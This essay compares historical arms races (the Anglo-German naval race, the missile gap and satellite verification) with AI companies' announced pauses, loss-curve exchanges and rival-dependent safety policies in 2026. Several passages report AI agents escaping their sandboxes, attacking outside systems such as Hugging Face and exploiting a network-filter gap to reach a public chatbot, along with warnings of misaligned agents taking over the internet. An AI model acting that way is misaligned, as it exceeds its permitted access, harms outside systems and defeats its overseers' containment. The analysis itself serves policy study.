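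Germany could have corrected the mistake earlier, but Sondhaus writes that Tirpitz let the rumor stand while he waited to see how many ships Britain would order. By the time he explained himself, the British had caught him doing something he had always denied. Admiral Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, wrote to the king's secretary, "We must have a large margin against lying." The attaché was also refused entry to the Danzig yard, which he took as further evidence that Germany was hiding its progress.

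### Why openness about numbers did not end the naval race

On March 29, 1909, the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told Parliament that Germany had now declared it would not speed up its naval program and would not have 13 dreadnoughts ready before the end of 1912 (Hansard, *Vote of Censure*). Grey accepted that this was Germany's honest intention. But intentions could change, and the declaration did not prevent Germany from stockpiling gun turrets without ordering ships to put them on. It also did not cover the design of the new ships or the years after 1912. So even a true declaration left open how fast Germany could build if it changed its mind, which was what worried the British most.

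Grey suggested that the two navies exchange shipbuilding figures directly, through their attachés. He said that information relayed to him from the German navy through its foreign ministry and an ambassador would never remove suspicion. The two sides took up the idea slowly. According to Seligmann (2024), in *Pulling Away from the Precipice*, a new British attaché, Hugh Watson, promoted it so eagerly in Berlin in 1910 that the Foreign Office reprimanded him for meddling in politics. The Evening Post's *Germany and Britain* (1911) reported an agreement in principle in April 1911. A year later Winston Churchill, by then the minister for the navy, told Parliament that negotiations were still in progress (Hansard, 1912), but they came to nothing.

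An exchange might have prevented another scare, but it could hardly have ended the race, because the two governments wanted incompatible things. Tirpitz wanted a fleet two thirds the size of Britain's, large enough to have a real chance in the North Sea. Britain, which depended on the sea for its food and had only a small army, would not accept that risk. Grey conceded that any agreement would have to preserve British superiority and that a German government could not easily defend such a deal to its public.

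In March 1912 Churchill promised to describe the naval situation to Parliament "with perfect openness", and Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1912-13* gives the figures. Britain would build 60 percent more dreadnoughts than Germany under the existing German law, and two for every ship Germany added beyond that law. If Germany built less, Britain would too. Churchill expected Germany to start three ships in 1913 and Britain five. If both took a "holiday" that year, none of the eight would be built. Neither side would need a treaty, and Britain would take little risk, since it normally began its ships after Germany had begun its own.

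The offer was generous by one of Churchill's own measures. He argued that sea battles depend on the difference in size between two fleets, not the ratio, and the holiday would have made that difference two ships smaller than it would otherwise have been. But it would have confirmed Germany in second place. The Kaiser replied that such an arrangement was possible only between allies, and Germany rebuffed two further offers in 1913 (Maurer 2014). German leaders suspected a trick. Tirpitz also feared that the idea would appeal to the many members of the German parliament who disliked paying for his fleet, and a pause threatened jobs in the shipyards.

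Historians disagree about whether Churchill was serious. Maurer thinks he was, and notes that in 1914 Churchill also wanted to propose mutual inspections, to reduce spying and the suspicion it caused. Dirk Bönker, in 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), regards the talk of holidays as pure propaganda. Churchill's letters support both readings. He wrote that he did not expect an agreement, and he hoped a German refusal would help him defend naval spending against critics in his own party.

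Britain gained more by outbuilding Germany than by explaining its plans. When war began in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts built or under construction and Germany had 26. Even Tirpitz had concluded by that spring that more ships would be counterproductive, although the Kaiser still wanted them. This partly fits the patent-race models in which a follower gives up as soon as the leader can see and answer each of its moves, and the leader can then relax. But Germany took about five years to give up, during which Britain kept building and relations between the two countries worsened.

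### How the missile gap appeared and disappeared

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The launches showed that Soviet rockets could reach the United States, but not how many the Soviet Union was building. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged Americans to think the worst by boasting of mass production. In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, Kennedy warned of a dangerous "gap" in missiles that would be at its worst between 1960 and 1964.

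American intelligence agencies disagreed about the size of the gap. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a CIA memo, lists the forecasts each agency made in 1960. The table compares them with later estimates. All figures are for Soviet ICBMs ready on their launchers.

| Who made the estimate | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
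| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| All agencies together, June 1961 | 50–100 | – |
| Air Force, dissenting, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |
| All agencies together, September 1961 | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 |

The numbers fell because the United States could now photograph more of the Soviet Union. U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of it from 1956 until May 1960, when a Soviet missile shot one down. Their photographs showed hardly any ICBM sites but covered too little of the country to be reassuring. In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together.

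According to the September 1961 estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, analysts had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and many of the places they had suspected turned out to be empty. They had also learned that launch sites in the field looked much like those at the Soviet test range, so they knew what to look for. They believed the count was low because Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their first ICBMs, which were powerful but cumbersome, and to wait for a better model.

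The Air Force still disagreed, arguing that the first missiles performed so well that the Soviet Union must have deployed many of them. Better evidence narrowed the dispute but did not end it, and each service's estimate supported its own case for new weapons. A later *National Intelligence Estimate* counted 105 to 120 working launchers in October 1963, close to what the majority had forecast.

### Whether the truth calmed the Americans

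The correction reduced the fear of a surprise attack. The September estimate concluded that the existing Soviet ICBMs were a grave threat to some American cities but only a limited threat to the nuclear forces that would retaliate. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, told WGBH years later that he and his superior, Robert McNamara, had already decided by February or March 1961 that the gap was "a hundred and 80 degrees off" and favored the United States. McNamara told reporters this, which embarrassed the White House because President Kennedy had campaigned on the gap.

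The United States kept building, however. By 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 41 submarines armed with Polaris missiles. That year McNamara said publicly that better information about Soviet plans would have made so large an arsenal unnecessary. In 1961 he knew roughly how many missiles the Soviet Union had but not how many it would build, so he insured against a large program. The Admiralty had reasoned the same way in 1909. A Foreign Office clerk of the time wrote that what mattered was not what the Germans said they intended but "what they can do when the need arises".

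An accurate count of Soviet missiles may still have prevented a larger American buildup, since some Air Force commanders wanted several thousand Minutemen. But budget limits also held the number down, and no one can say how large the force would have been if the old estimates had not been corrected.

### Gilpatric's speech and the Soviet response

On October 21, 1961, Gilpatric told business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia, that the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union. He listed 600 heavy bombers, dozens of ICBMs and six submarines carrying 96 missiles. Even after a Soviet surprise attack, he said, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets could use in a first strike. Time's *Our Real Strength* reported that the State Department and President Kennedy had approved the speech.

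In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), Gilpatric said the speech was meant partly for Moscow, because of the crisis over access to Berlin, and partly for America's NATO allies. A memo to Kennedy's national security adviser, *U.S. Public Position on our Defense Capability*, had warned that many opinion leaders abroad thought the United States was behind. The administration therefore had a reason to publish the truth, even though it already had the military benefit of knowing it.

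It is hard to show that the speech made Khrushchev more careful over Berlin. On October 17, four days before Gilpatric spoke, he had already dropped his deadline for a settlement there. His defense minister answered with an angry speech, and American and Soviet tanks faced each other in Berlin the following week.

The more serious charge is that the speech helped cause the Cuban missile crisis. In the spring of 1962 Khrushchev decided to send nuclear missiles to Cuba secretly. According to the September 1961 estimate, the Soviet Union had few ICBMs but about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of which threatened Europe. The plan could have appealed to Khrushchev because missiles of that kind could reach the United States from Cuba. It provided for about 40 launchers, more than the ICBM force that American analysts had counted a year before, and it was a quick way to reduce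 the Soviet disadvantage, which he could no longer hide by boasting.

In 1964 Arnold Horelick, an analyst at RAND, argued that this was the main motive. In his memoirs, Khrushchev emphasized the defense of Cuba, which CIA-backed exiles had invaded in April 1961, but added that the missiles would have evened out the balance of power. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked with Soviet archives, found that both the fear of losing Cuba and the nuclear balance mattered. Khrushchev also resented the American missiles in Turkey, across the Black Sea.

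Even if the nuclear balance was Khrushchev's main motive, Gilpatric's speech may not have prompted the decision on Cuba. Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had. He learned from the speech that the Americans knew it too and were willing to tell the world. But McNamara had said something similar in February, and seven months passed between the speech and the decision. The speech probably made the Soviet weakness more damaging by ending the bluff. Without it, Khrushchev would still have been behind and had an ally to protect.

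The evidence that the speech caused the later Soviet build-up is weaker. In September 1961, analysts already believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable. Construction also did not surge after the speech. In 1963 American intelligence found that the Soviet Union had begun all 18 of its known ICBM complexes before December 1961. It described 1962 as a "year of reappraisal", mainly because of technical trouble with the new missiles. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) judged that the Soviet Union would not accept inferiority but would try to offset it by other means, such as missile defenses. It added that the Soviet Union did not seem to be trying to match American numbers.

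They soon had to revise that view. The CIA's *NIE 11-8-64* (1964) forecast "some hundreds" of Soviet ICBM launchers by the end of the decade, but the Soviet Union had more than a thousand. By then it had suffered a public defeat over Cuba, replaced Khrushchev, and watched the United States build a thousand of its own. Any of these events could have influenced the Soviet buildup more than a speech did, although all of them would have reminded Soviet leaders that they were behind. American analysts had overestimated the Soviet force when they could see little of it. They underestimated its growth even after they could see it well, because photographs showed launchers under construction but not those still to be ordered.

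### When states reveal a secret advantage

Kennedy's government had to weigh the political value of revealing its lead against the danger of provoking a response. Green and Long study this choice in *Conceal or Reveal* for "clandestine capabilities", military advantages that work only as long as a rival doesn't understand them. A state must reveal such an advantage to impress a rival with it, but the rival may then find a countermeasure.

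Scholars had mostly expected states to keep their military capabilities secret. Green and Long argue that revealing one can be worthwhile in a long peacetime competition, depending on two conditions. The first is how unique the capability is, because a state loses less by exposing something it could duplicate in another way. The second is how well the rival is likely to respond, because a state is more willing to reveal an advantage if it doubts the rival can counter it.

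The test case is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines, whose history Holmes (2020) summarizes in *Article Review 145*. Early Soviet submarines carried short-range missiles and had to approach the American coast. As Soviet missiles and Western tracking improved, the submarines stayed in waters near home, where Soviet ships and aircraft could protect them. The United States had to reconsider what to reveal as each side's technology changed. Holmes adds that a navy can disclose part of a capability, for example by showing that it can hit ships at a certain distance while keeping the missile's technical details secret.

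Gilpatric's speech similarly gave numbers of weapons and a conclusion about who was ahead, but didn't explain how the United States knew. The US government didn't publicly confirm that it photographed other countries from space until 1978. The Soviet Union could learn from the speech that its bluff had failed, but not which sites the satellites had missed.

Green and Long explain when a state gains by revealing an advantage, but not whether the revelation calms its rival. Some disclosures are meant to alarm the rival. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* discusses revealing just enough of a new capability to make competitors spend money on defenses against something they only partly understand. That may be good strategy against an enemy, but a state that wants its rival to slow down has to avoid even appearing to do this.

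### From Open Skies to satellites

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, before the United States had spy satellites, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange complete blueprints of their military installations and allow each other to photograph them from the air. Khrushchev rejected the plan, known as Open Skies, as an espionage scheme.

Open Skies, which Eisenhower proposed at the 1955 Geneva summit, offered both sides the same terms but would have revealed more about the Soviet Union. Americans already published much about their own bases, factories and military budgets, while secrecy was one of the few advantages the weaker Soviet side had. Aerial photographs would have shown that the Soviet Union had fewer bombers than Americans feared, but they would also have given the United States a list of targets. Khrushchev had some reason to be suspicious,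 because Eisenhower had already approved the development of the U-2 spy plane. U-2s began flying over the Soviet Union without permission a year after the summit, and the next summit collapsed after the Soviet Union shot one down in 1960.

Satellites raised less of a legal problem. Sputnik had crossed other countries without their permission, and none had protested, so the Soviet Union could not easily claim that its sovereignty extended into orbit. For a time it still pressed the United Nations to condemn spying from space, but it dropped the demand in 1963, after its own photographic satellites had begun to work in 1962.

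In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their long-range missiles and missile defenses. To check compliance, they relied on "national technical means of verification", which included satellites. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites when they were used for this purpose, and not to deliberately hide weapons in ways that would prevent verification. They also set up a joint commission to discuss ambiguous findings privately.

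Satellite observation was easier to accept than Open Skies or Gilpatric's speech. Both sides had satellites by then, so either would have lost its own view of its rival by interfering with the other's. The evidence also arrived steadily, and no official had to announce on a particular day that the other side was weak. The September 1961 estimate was that preparing a launch site took well over a year, so a government that photographed its rival every few weeks could respond to a few new silos before they became a large force.

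Exposure had also become less dangerous. In 1961 Soviet ICBMs stood on unprotected launch pads, and an enemy who knew where they were could destroy them. By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union both had missiles in hardened silos and in submarines that satellites couldn't track underwater. Each country could let the other count its launchers without making itself vulnerable to a disarming strike.

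But mutual observation was not enough on its own. The largest Soviet build-up took place in the 1960s, while American satellites were photographing it. The agreement came only after the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers, when neither side had much hope of a decisive lead. Routine observation made a deal possible and prevented another scare on the scale of the missile gap. But after 1972 the competition moved to what satellites couldn't see, as both countries put several warheads on each missile.

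### How far the cases carry over to AI

The Admiralty's mistake is the easiest to imagine repeating. Analysts can photograph data centers and estimate how many chips they hold, much as Dawson looked at keels and counted tons of nickel. If they assume that a rival turns all its visible resources into progress, their own side may race against a lead that doesn't exist. Grey's proposed remedy, a direct exchange of information between the people who have it, could correct such an error. It would help less if each side insisted on being ahead, as Britain and Germany did.

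The *Dreadnought* is a more troubling precedent for a leader. By launching it, Britain showed the world a better kind of ship and made its own older fleet less valuable. But Germany needed about three years to build each copy, and Britain could watch it do so. When an AI company demonstrates a new ability, its competitors may need only months to follow. If the public can use the model, competitors can train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation.

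The missile gap suggests that a leader who learns its rival is behind should decide separately whether to announce it. Knowing is enough to let the leader slow down. Announcing it may win over customers or allies, but it also means the rival can no longer pretend to be level. Khrushchev tried to catch up quickly by placing missiles in Cuba, and an AI rival that is behind could try to do so by stealing model weights or skipping safety tests. The comparison is limited because the Soviet Union faced a threat to its survival, while most companies that fall behind only lose business. A government that expects AI to decide the balance of power would be closer to Khrushchev's position.

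Satellite monitoring is the hardest part of the Cold War case to reproduce for AI. A photograph of a silo door shows a rival that a missile is there but not how to build one, so neither superpower gave up its designs by being watched. Evidence about an AI model usually also reveals something about how to build it. Responding to Green and Long in *Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) raised the risk of technological diffusion, which is unusually large with AI. Green and Long reason that a state can risk revealing an advantage that its rival is slow to counter, but an AI follower can respond to a revealed method by using it. AI developers also have no equivalent of the missile submarine, a reserve that stays safe however much the other side learns.

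## AI companies in 2026: announced pauses, shared data and rivals' responses

Between August and early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused or delayed some of their training, published figures they had previously kept secret and urged their competitors to slow down too. A competitor could respond by praising the idea, by publishing figures of its own or by training more slowly. Praise would hardly set the competitor back, while slower training would set it back the most and is the hardest of the three for outsiders to observe.

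### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from the sandbox, the isolated environment where the company was running them. They attacked computers they had no instructions to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its training on August 18. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) added that the company was shifting resources to safety.

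A second escape followed on September 20. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an agent intended to look up information used a gap in the sandbox's network filter to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. On September 25 OpenAI announced that it had stopped training its newest models, testing them and running them with access to tools. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers continued. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reported that the repairs made after the first attack were insufficient. KQED linked the pause to agents that had probed government websites in unexpected ways, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

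These pauses were partly restraint, since OpenAI could have carried on with a leaky sandbox, and partly repair. A company with no interest in pacing might also stop after two escapes in three months, if only to avoid a third. By Kydd's reasoning about costly signals, a rival learns little about a company's intentions from a step that both kinds of company would take. OpenAI's decision not to resume the training run in which the September escape occurred was more informative, because it would instead start a new run with more alignment work and lose whatever it had spent on the old one.

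OpenAI later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Outsiders can't measure how much the pause hurt OpenAI's competitive position. By November, OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra on the market and a stronger model in-house, so either the pause was short or much of the work on these models was already complete.

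Anthropic slowed some of its work at about the same time. A review of more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests had found three cases in which its own models reached real systems outside the test environment. According to 北京商报, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze the configuration of some reinforcement learning environments and paused nonessential training. The similar timing does not show reciprocity, because each company had its own escapes to deal with and did not need the other's example to do so.

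### Endorsements within nine hours

On September 12, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei published his first essay on pacing. He warned that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned version of the July swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not ask anyone to stop training. Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators. The essay's other two steps, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries and coordination with authoritarian governments, depended on other companies and governments.

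*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives a timeline of the reactions to the essay, which appeared at 10 a.m. Washington time. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed at 7 p.m. but added that the details needed working through. Musk's support was the most surprising because he had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown.

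Agreeing that day did not commit anyone to a slower training run, and it was politically convenient. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. Chief executives who feared a harsh law had reason to endorse voluntary pacing whether or not they intended to slow down. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".

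Still, public agreement can matter in a trust dilemma. Before September 12, a company considering a slowdown could assume that Musk would ignore it. Afterward, the company had only slight reason to think he would not.

Outside inspection was the part of Amodei's plan that rivals matched. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI has also committed to embedded evaluators. On September 29 leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that Amodei says recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. A company can accept an auditor without falling behind its rivals, which may be why outside inspection spread faster than slowing down training did.

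Amodei says good practices also spread through hiring, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says that after a few such messages other companies become much more interested in those practices. In this account, rivals copy restraint to compete for staff, so they don't need to trust Anthropic. However, the evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and he concedes that although a company has more influence on others' practices when it leads, its lead also speeds up the field.

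Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing to superintelligence to set an example, Anthropic induces its rivals both to copy its safety practices and to race as well. He considers this a bad trade because those practices are far from adequate, particularly as Amodei admits that a company can set an example from second place.

### The antitrust suit

Six days after the endorsements, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, though Altman had said that safety work did not need to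 wait for one.

American antitrust law targets agreements between competitors, so a company that decides alone to train more slowly is on safer ground than one that promises to do so if its rival does. But the models of repeated play favor conditional promises. The suit therefore gives companies a reason to present each step as an independent decision and to announce it publicly rather than arrange it privately. It also makes their behavior harder to interpret, because evidence that one company slowed down in return for another's slowdown would help the plaintiffs.

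Sharing data raises a similar problem, because AI companies that exchange training figures to support a common limit would be acting much like the cartels that exchanged sales figures, though for a different purpose. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this in November for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators.

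### Releases in the weeks that followed

Leading developers kept releasing models in the two months after September 12. Meta introduced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on October 12, and Anthropic itself introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. Google released new versions of Gemini 4. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors, the same feedback that had alarmed Amodei in September, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

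A release is weak evidence about restraint, because a company may have trained the model months earlier. A developer that slowed training on September 13 could still have released a model in October. The fall releases therefore rule out an immediate halt to launches but not a slowdown in training.

Chinese developers also kept releasing models. Berkowitz wrote in September that no one in China was having a similar moment of doubt. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and made its weights public on November 4, a step it can't undo. In mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it said rivaled the models of Anthropic and OpenAI.

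Moonshot did show restraint in one area. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model still scored well above the previous one, which got 33 percent. Nothing connects this decision to the American essays, but it is evidence against the claim, which Sacks and others were repeating in September, that China's developers have no safety qualms.

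### An exchange of loss curves

When OpenAI published its pretraining loss on November 22, a rival matched the move much more closely than anyone had matched a pause. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers compare their models on this measure and use it to inform common safety standards. Pachocki thought the need for such standards outweighed the concern about revealing OpenAI's position. Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own loss curve, going back to the first Claude model of 2023. Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind".

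Anthropic probably had motives besides reciprocity. Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for a disclosure that hurt its own interests, and quoted the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's reaction: "More than Anthropic did!" Anthropic had a reputation for openness to protect. Kaplan also wanted to argue that loss alone is a poor basis for limits, and Anthropic's figures supported that argument.

OpenAI's disclosure may also have been partly a response to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which in September had given a snapshot of how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides up its compute. Both companies made themselves easier to compare without waiting for a treaty or a regulator.

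Anthropic included three models it had not released. The table gives the figures for the second half of 2026, as 机器之心 reported them. The capability score is Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many tests into one number. Higher scores and lower losses are better.

| Month | Best released model | Its loss | Its score | Internal model's loss | Internal model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
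| August | Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| September | Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

In August, Anthropic's internal model was 1.2 points ahead of the best model available to the public. By November the gap had grown to 6.9 points, because the released models had gained 4.8 points and the internal ones 10.5. A competitor who judged Anthropic by its products would therefore have underestimated its progress by more than half, while the industry was endorsing a slower pace. The comparison covers only three pairs of models, and the gap depends partly on when Anthropic chose to release each one. Still, the pattern is consistent with Anthropic holding back its releases more than its research.

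A company that holds back an AI system for safety also hides its progress, which makes restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Publishing figures like these reduces that difficulty.

The data the two companies exchanged do not clearly show how far apart they are. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 and the company's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732. Anthropic's figures are on a different scale, so the two curves show each company's trend but not which company is ahead. On Anthropic's capability index, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, about the same as Anthropic's internal model from August. That would put OpenAI roughly three months behind, but it compares a released model with an unreleased one. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, and it had no score for OpenAI's strongest internal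 model.

OpenAI could conclude from the new data that it is further behind than it had thought, or that it is roughly level once it counts its own hidden model. Under the theory of revealed gaps, it would respond differently to each conclusion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which conclusion it drew, and one day after Kaplan's article it was too early to see any effect.

Google had not joined the exchange by then. One onlooker quoted by 机器之心 called on it to publish its own curve.

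### What the two companies announced on November 30

On November 30, Amodei announced the six-week delay in pretraining and two further steps. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. The company would also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to make later models more capable. Lotz reports that Amodei called this wait experimental and a first small step toward a speed limit.

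The loss curve that followed four days later made the delay look like less of a sacrifice than it had at first, because Anthropic was postponing its next model just after it had started using a much better one internally. The timing invites Reagan's objection to Gorbachev's test moratorium, that the side calling a halt had just finished its own work. The objection isn't conclusive. Every developer has just finished some model, so the same reasoning would disqualify every pause.

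Anthropic's three internal models appeared one to two months apart. At that rate, the 14-day wait would keep each new model out of capability research for roughly a quarter to a half of its time as the newest. Researchers would meanwhile use its predecessor, which in November would have meant a model 4.5 points weaker. The wait is a mild version of Gan's rule requiring a leader to do its research with older models. That rule raised the overall risk when the follower kept racing, but a two-week lag is too short to raise it much or to give a rival much reason to respond.

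OpenAI published its own proposals, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that developers should agree on limits to how far AI can surpass people, and should prove they have enough safeguards before crossing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". They also thought it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it or what would happen if a developer did not.

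Because the two texts appeared on the same day, OpenAI's is unlikely to have been a response to Anthropic's delay. In it, Altman and Brockman announced no new pause but pointed to the one in September, and argued that shared rules are needed so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

### Safety, compute or a lead to protect

The simplest explanation for these actions is that the companies were worried. Their agents had escaped several times. Both companies moved staff or resources to safety even though this somewhat hurt their products, and OpenAI gave up a training run. They could have done less if they had only wanted to appear careful.

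A company might also announce a delay because it lacks the compute to start its next training run, since it loses nothing by describing the wait as a choice. There is no direct evidence that this happened. Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing figures on its compute allocation before, during and after a delay. Kaplan's article is indirectly relevant because it points out that experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use a great deal of compute. A company that delays one pretraining run may therefore continue most of its research and keep most of its chips as busy as before.

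Sacks suspected that leading companies want rules that keep others down, which fits some proposals better than others. A speed limit preserves the existing order because everyone advances at the same rate, whereas a capability limit hurts the leader first because it has to stop while its followers catch up. Anthropic leads on its own index and has proposed speed limits, while OpenAI trails on that index and has proposed capability thresholds, so both proposals are consistent with self-interest. But Amodei also wants to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, which would restrict Anthropic early. And a delay that Anthropic undertakes alone can only shrink its lead.

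Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on November 19, and its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The price should have fallen if shareholders had thought that six weeks might lose Anthropic the race. A single day's trading has many causes, though, and some investors may value a company whose models are less likely to be stolen. Even so, the share price gives rivals no proof that Anthropic sacrificed anything by delaying.

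### Who slowed down because a rival did

The table separates what each company had done publicly by December 5.

| Company | In words | In data | In slower training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Endorsed Amodei's essay the same day | Loss curve, November 22 | Two pauses, both after escapes |
| Anthropic | Proposed pacing on September 12 | Loss curve, December 4 | Some training paused after escapes, next pretraining delayed from November |
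| Google | Endorsed the essay the same day | No loss curve | None known |
| SpaceX | Endorsed the essay within an hour | No loss curve known | None known |
| Meta | Chief scientist of Meta AI signed the July employee statement | No loss curve known | None known |
| Moonshot, Alibaba | No endorsement known | No loss curve known | None known |

The last column contains no clear case of a company slowing down because another had. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's first pause followed security failures at the companies themselves. Only Anthropic's November delay had no such trigger, and it came more than two months after OpenAI's last pause.

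The pauses may still have affected rivals. Determining whether Anthropic's delay slowed Google would require knowing how fast Google would have moved otherwise, and there is no comparable industry without such announcements. The escapes, the approaching elections and the White House's demands affected several companies at once, so even a general slowdown would have other plausible causes. A slowdown would also take time to appear, because a competitor that changed its training plans in December would release the affected models months later.

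Outsiders also can't see most training. On November 5 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published findings from its review of Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the speedup due to AI. Because the estimate is a comparison with 2025, it can't show whether anything changed after September 12. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, in order to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This illustrates Coe and Vaynman's transparency-security trade-off, since protecting that information left the public with METR's conclusions but little of what a suspicious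 rival would need to check them.

California and New York both set the threshold for their main rules on frontier models at 10^26 training operations, which left out most of the Claude models released in 2026. Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety rules depend partly on what their rivals do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, and it promised to announce any adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the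 protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In February 2026, Anthropic used the same reasoning about competitors when it dropped its pledge to stop training.

A clause like OpenAI's resembles the strategies that sustain cooperation in a repeated game, since one company's carelessness brings a response from another. The requirement to investigate before reacting is also sensible, because cooperation recovered in the experiments by Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber when players could tell an accident from a betrayal.

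But when an AI company responds to a rival's missing safeguards by relaxing its own, everyone bears the additional risk, and the rival may not mind. When a cartel member floods the market, by contrast, the others punish it by cutting the price, which benefits customers. These clauses also allow a company to loosen its safeguards when others are lax but don't oblige it to tighten them when others improve. OpenAI's clause refers to a rival's releases, so a model that a rival uses only in-house would not trigger it. Anthropic and OpenAI were both using models this way by November.

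### What the United States and China have set up

In a passage of the September essay that Berkowitz quotes, Amodei argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers, or the Chinese will overtake them. He estimates that lead at six to twelve months. If every American company matched Anthropic's six-week pause and no Chinese company did, the pause would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead.

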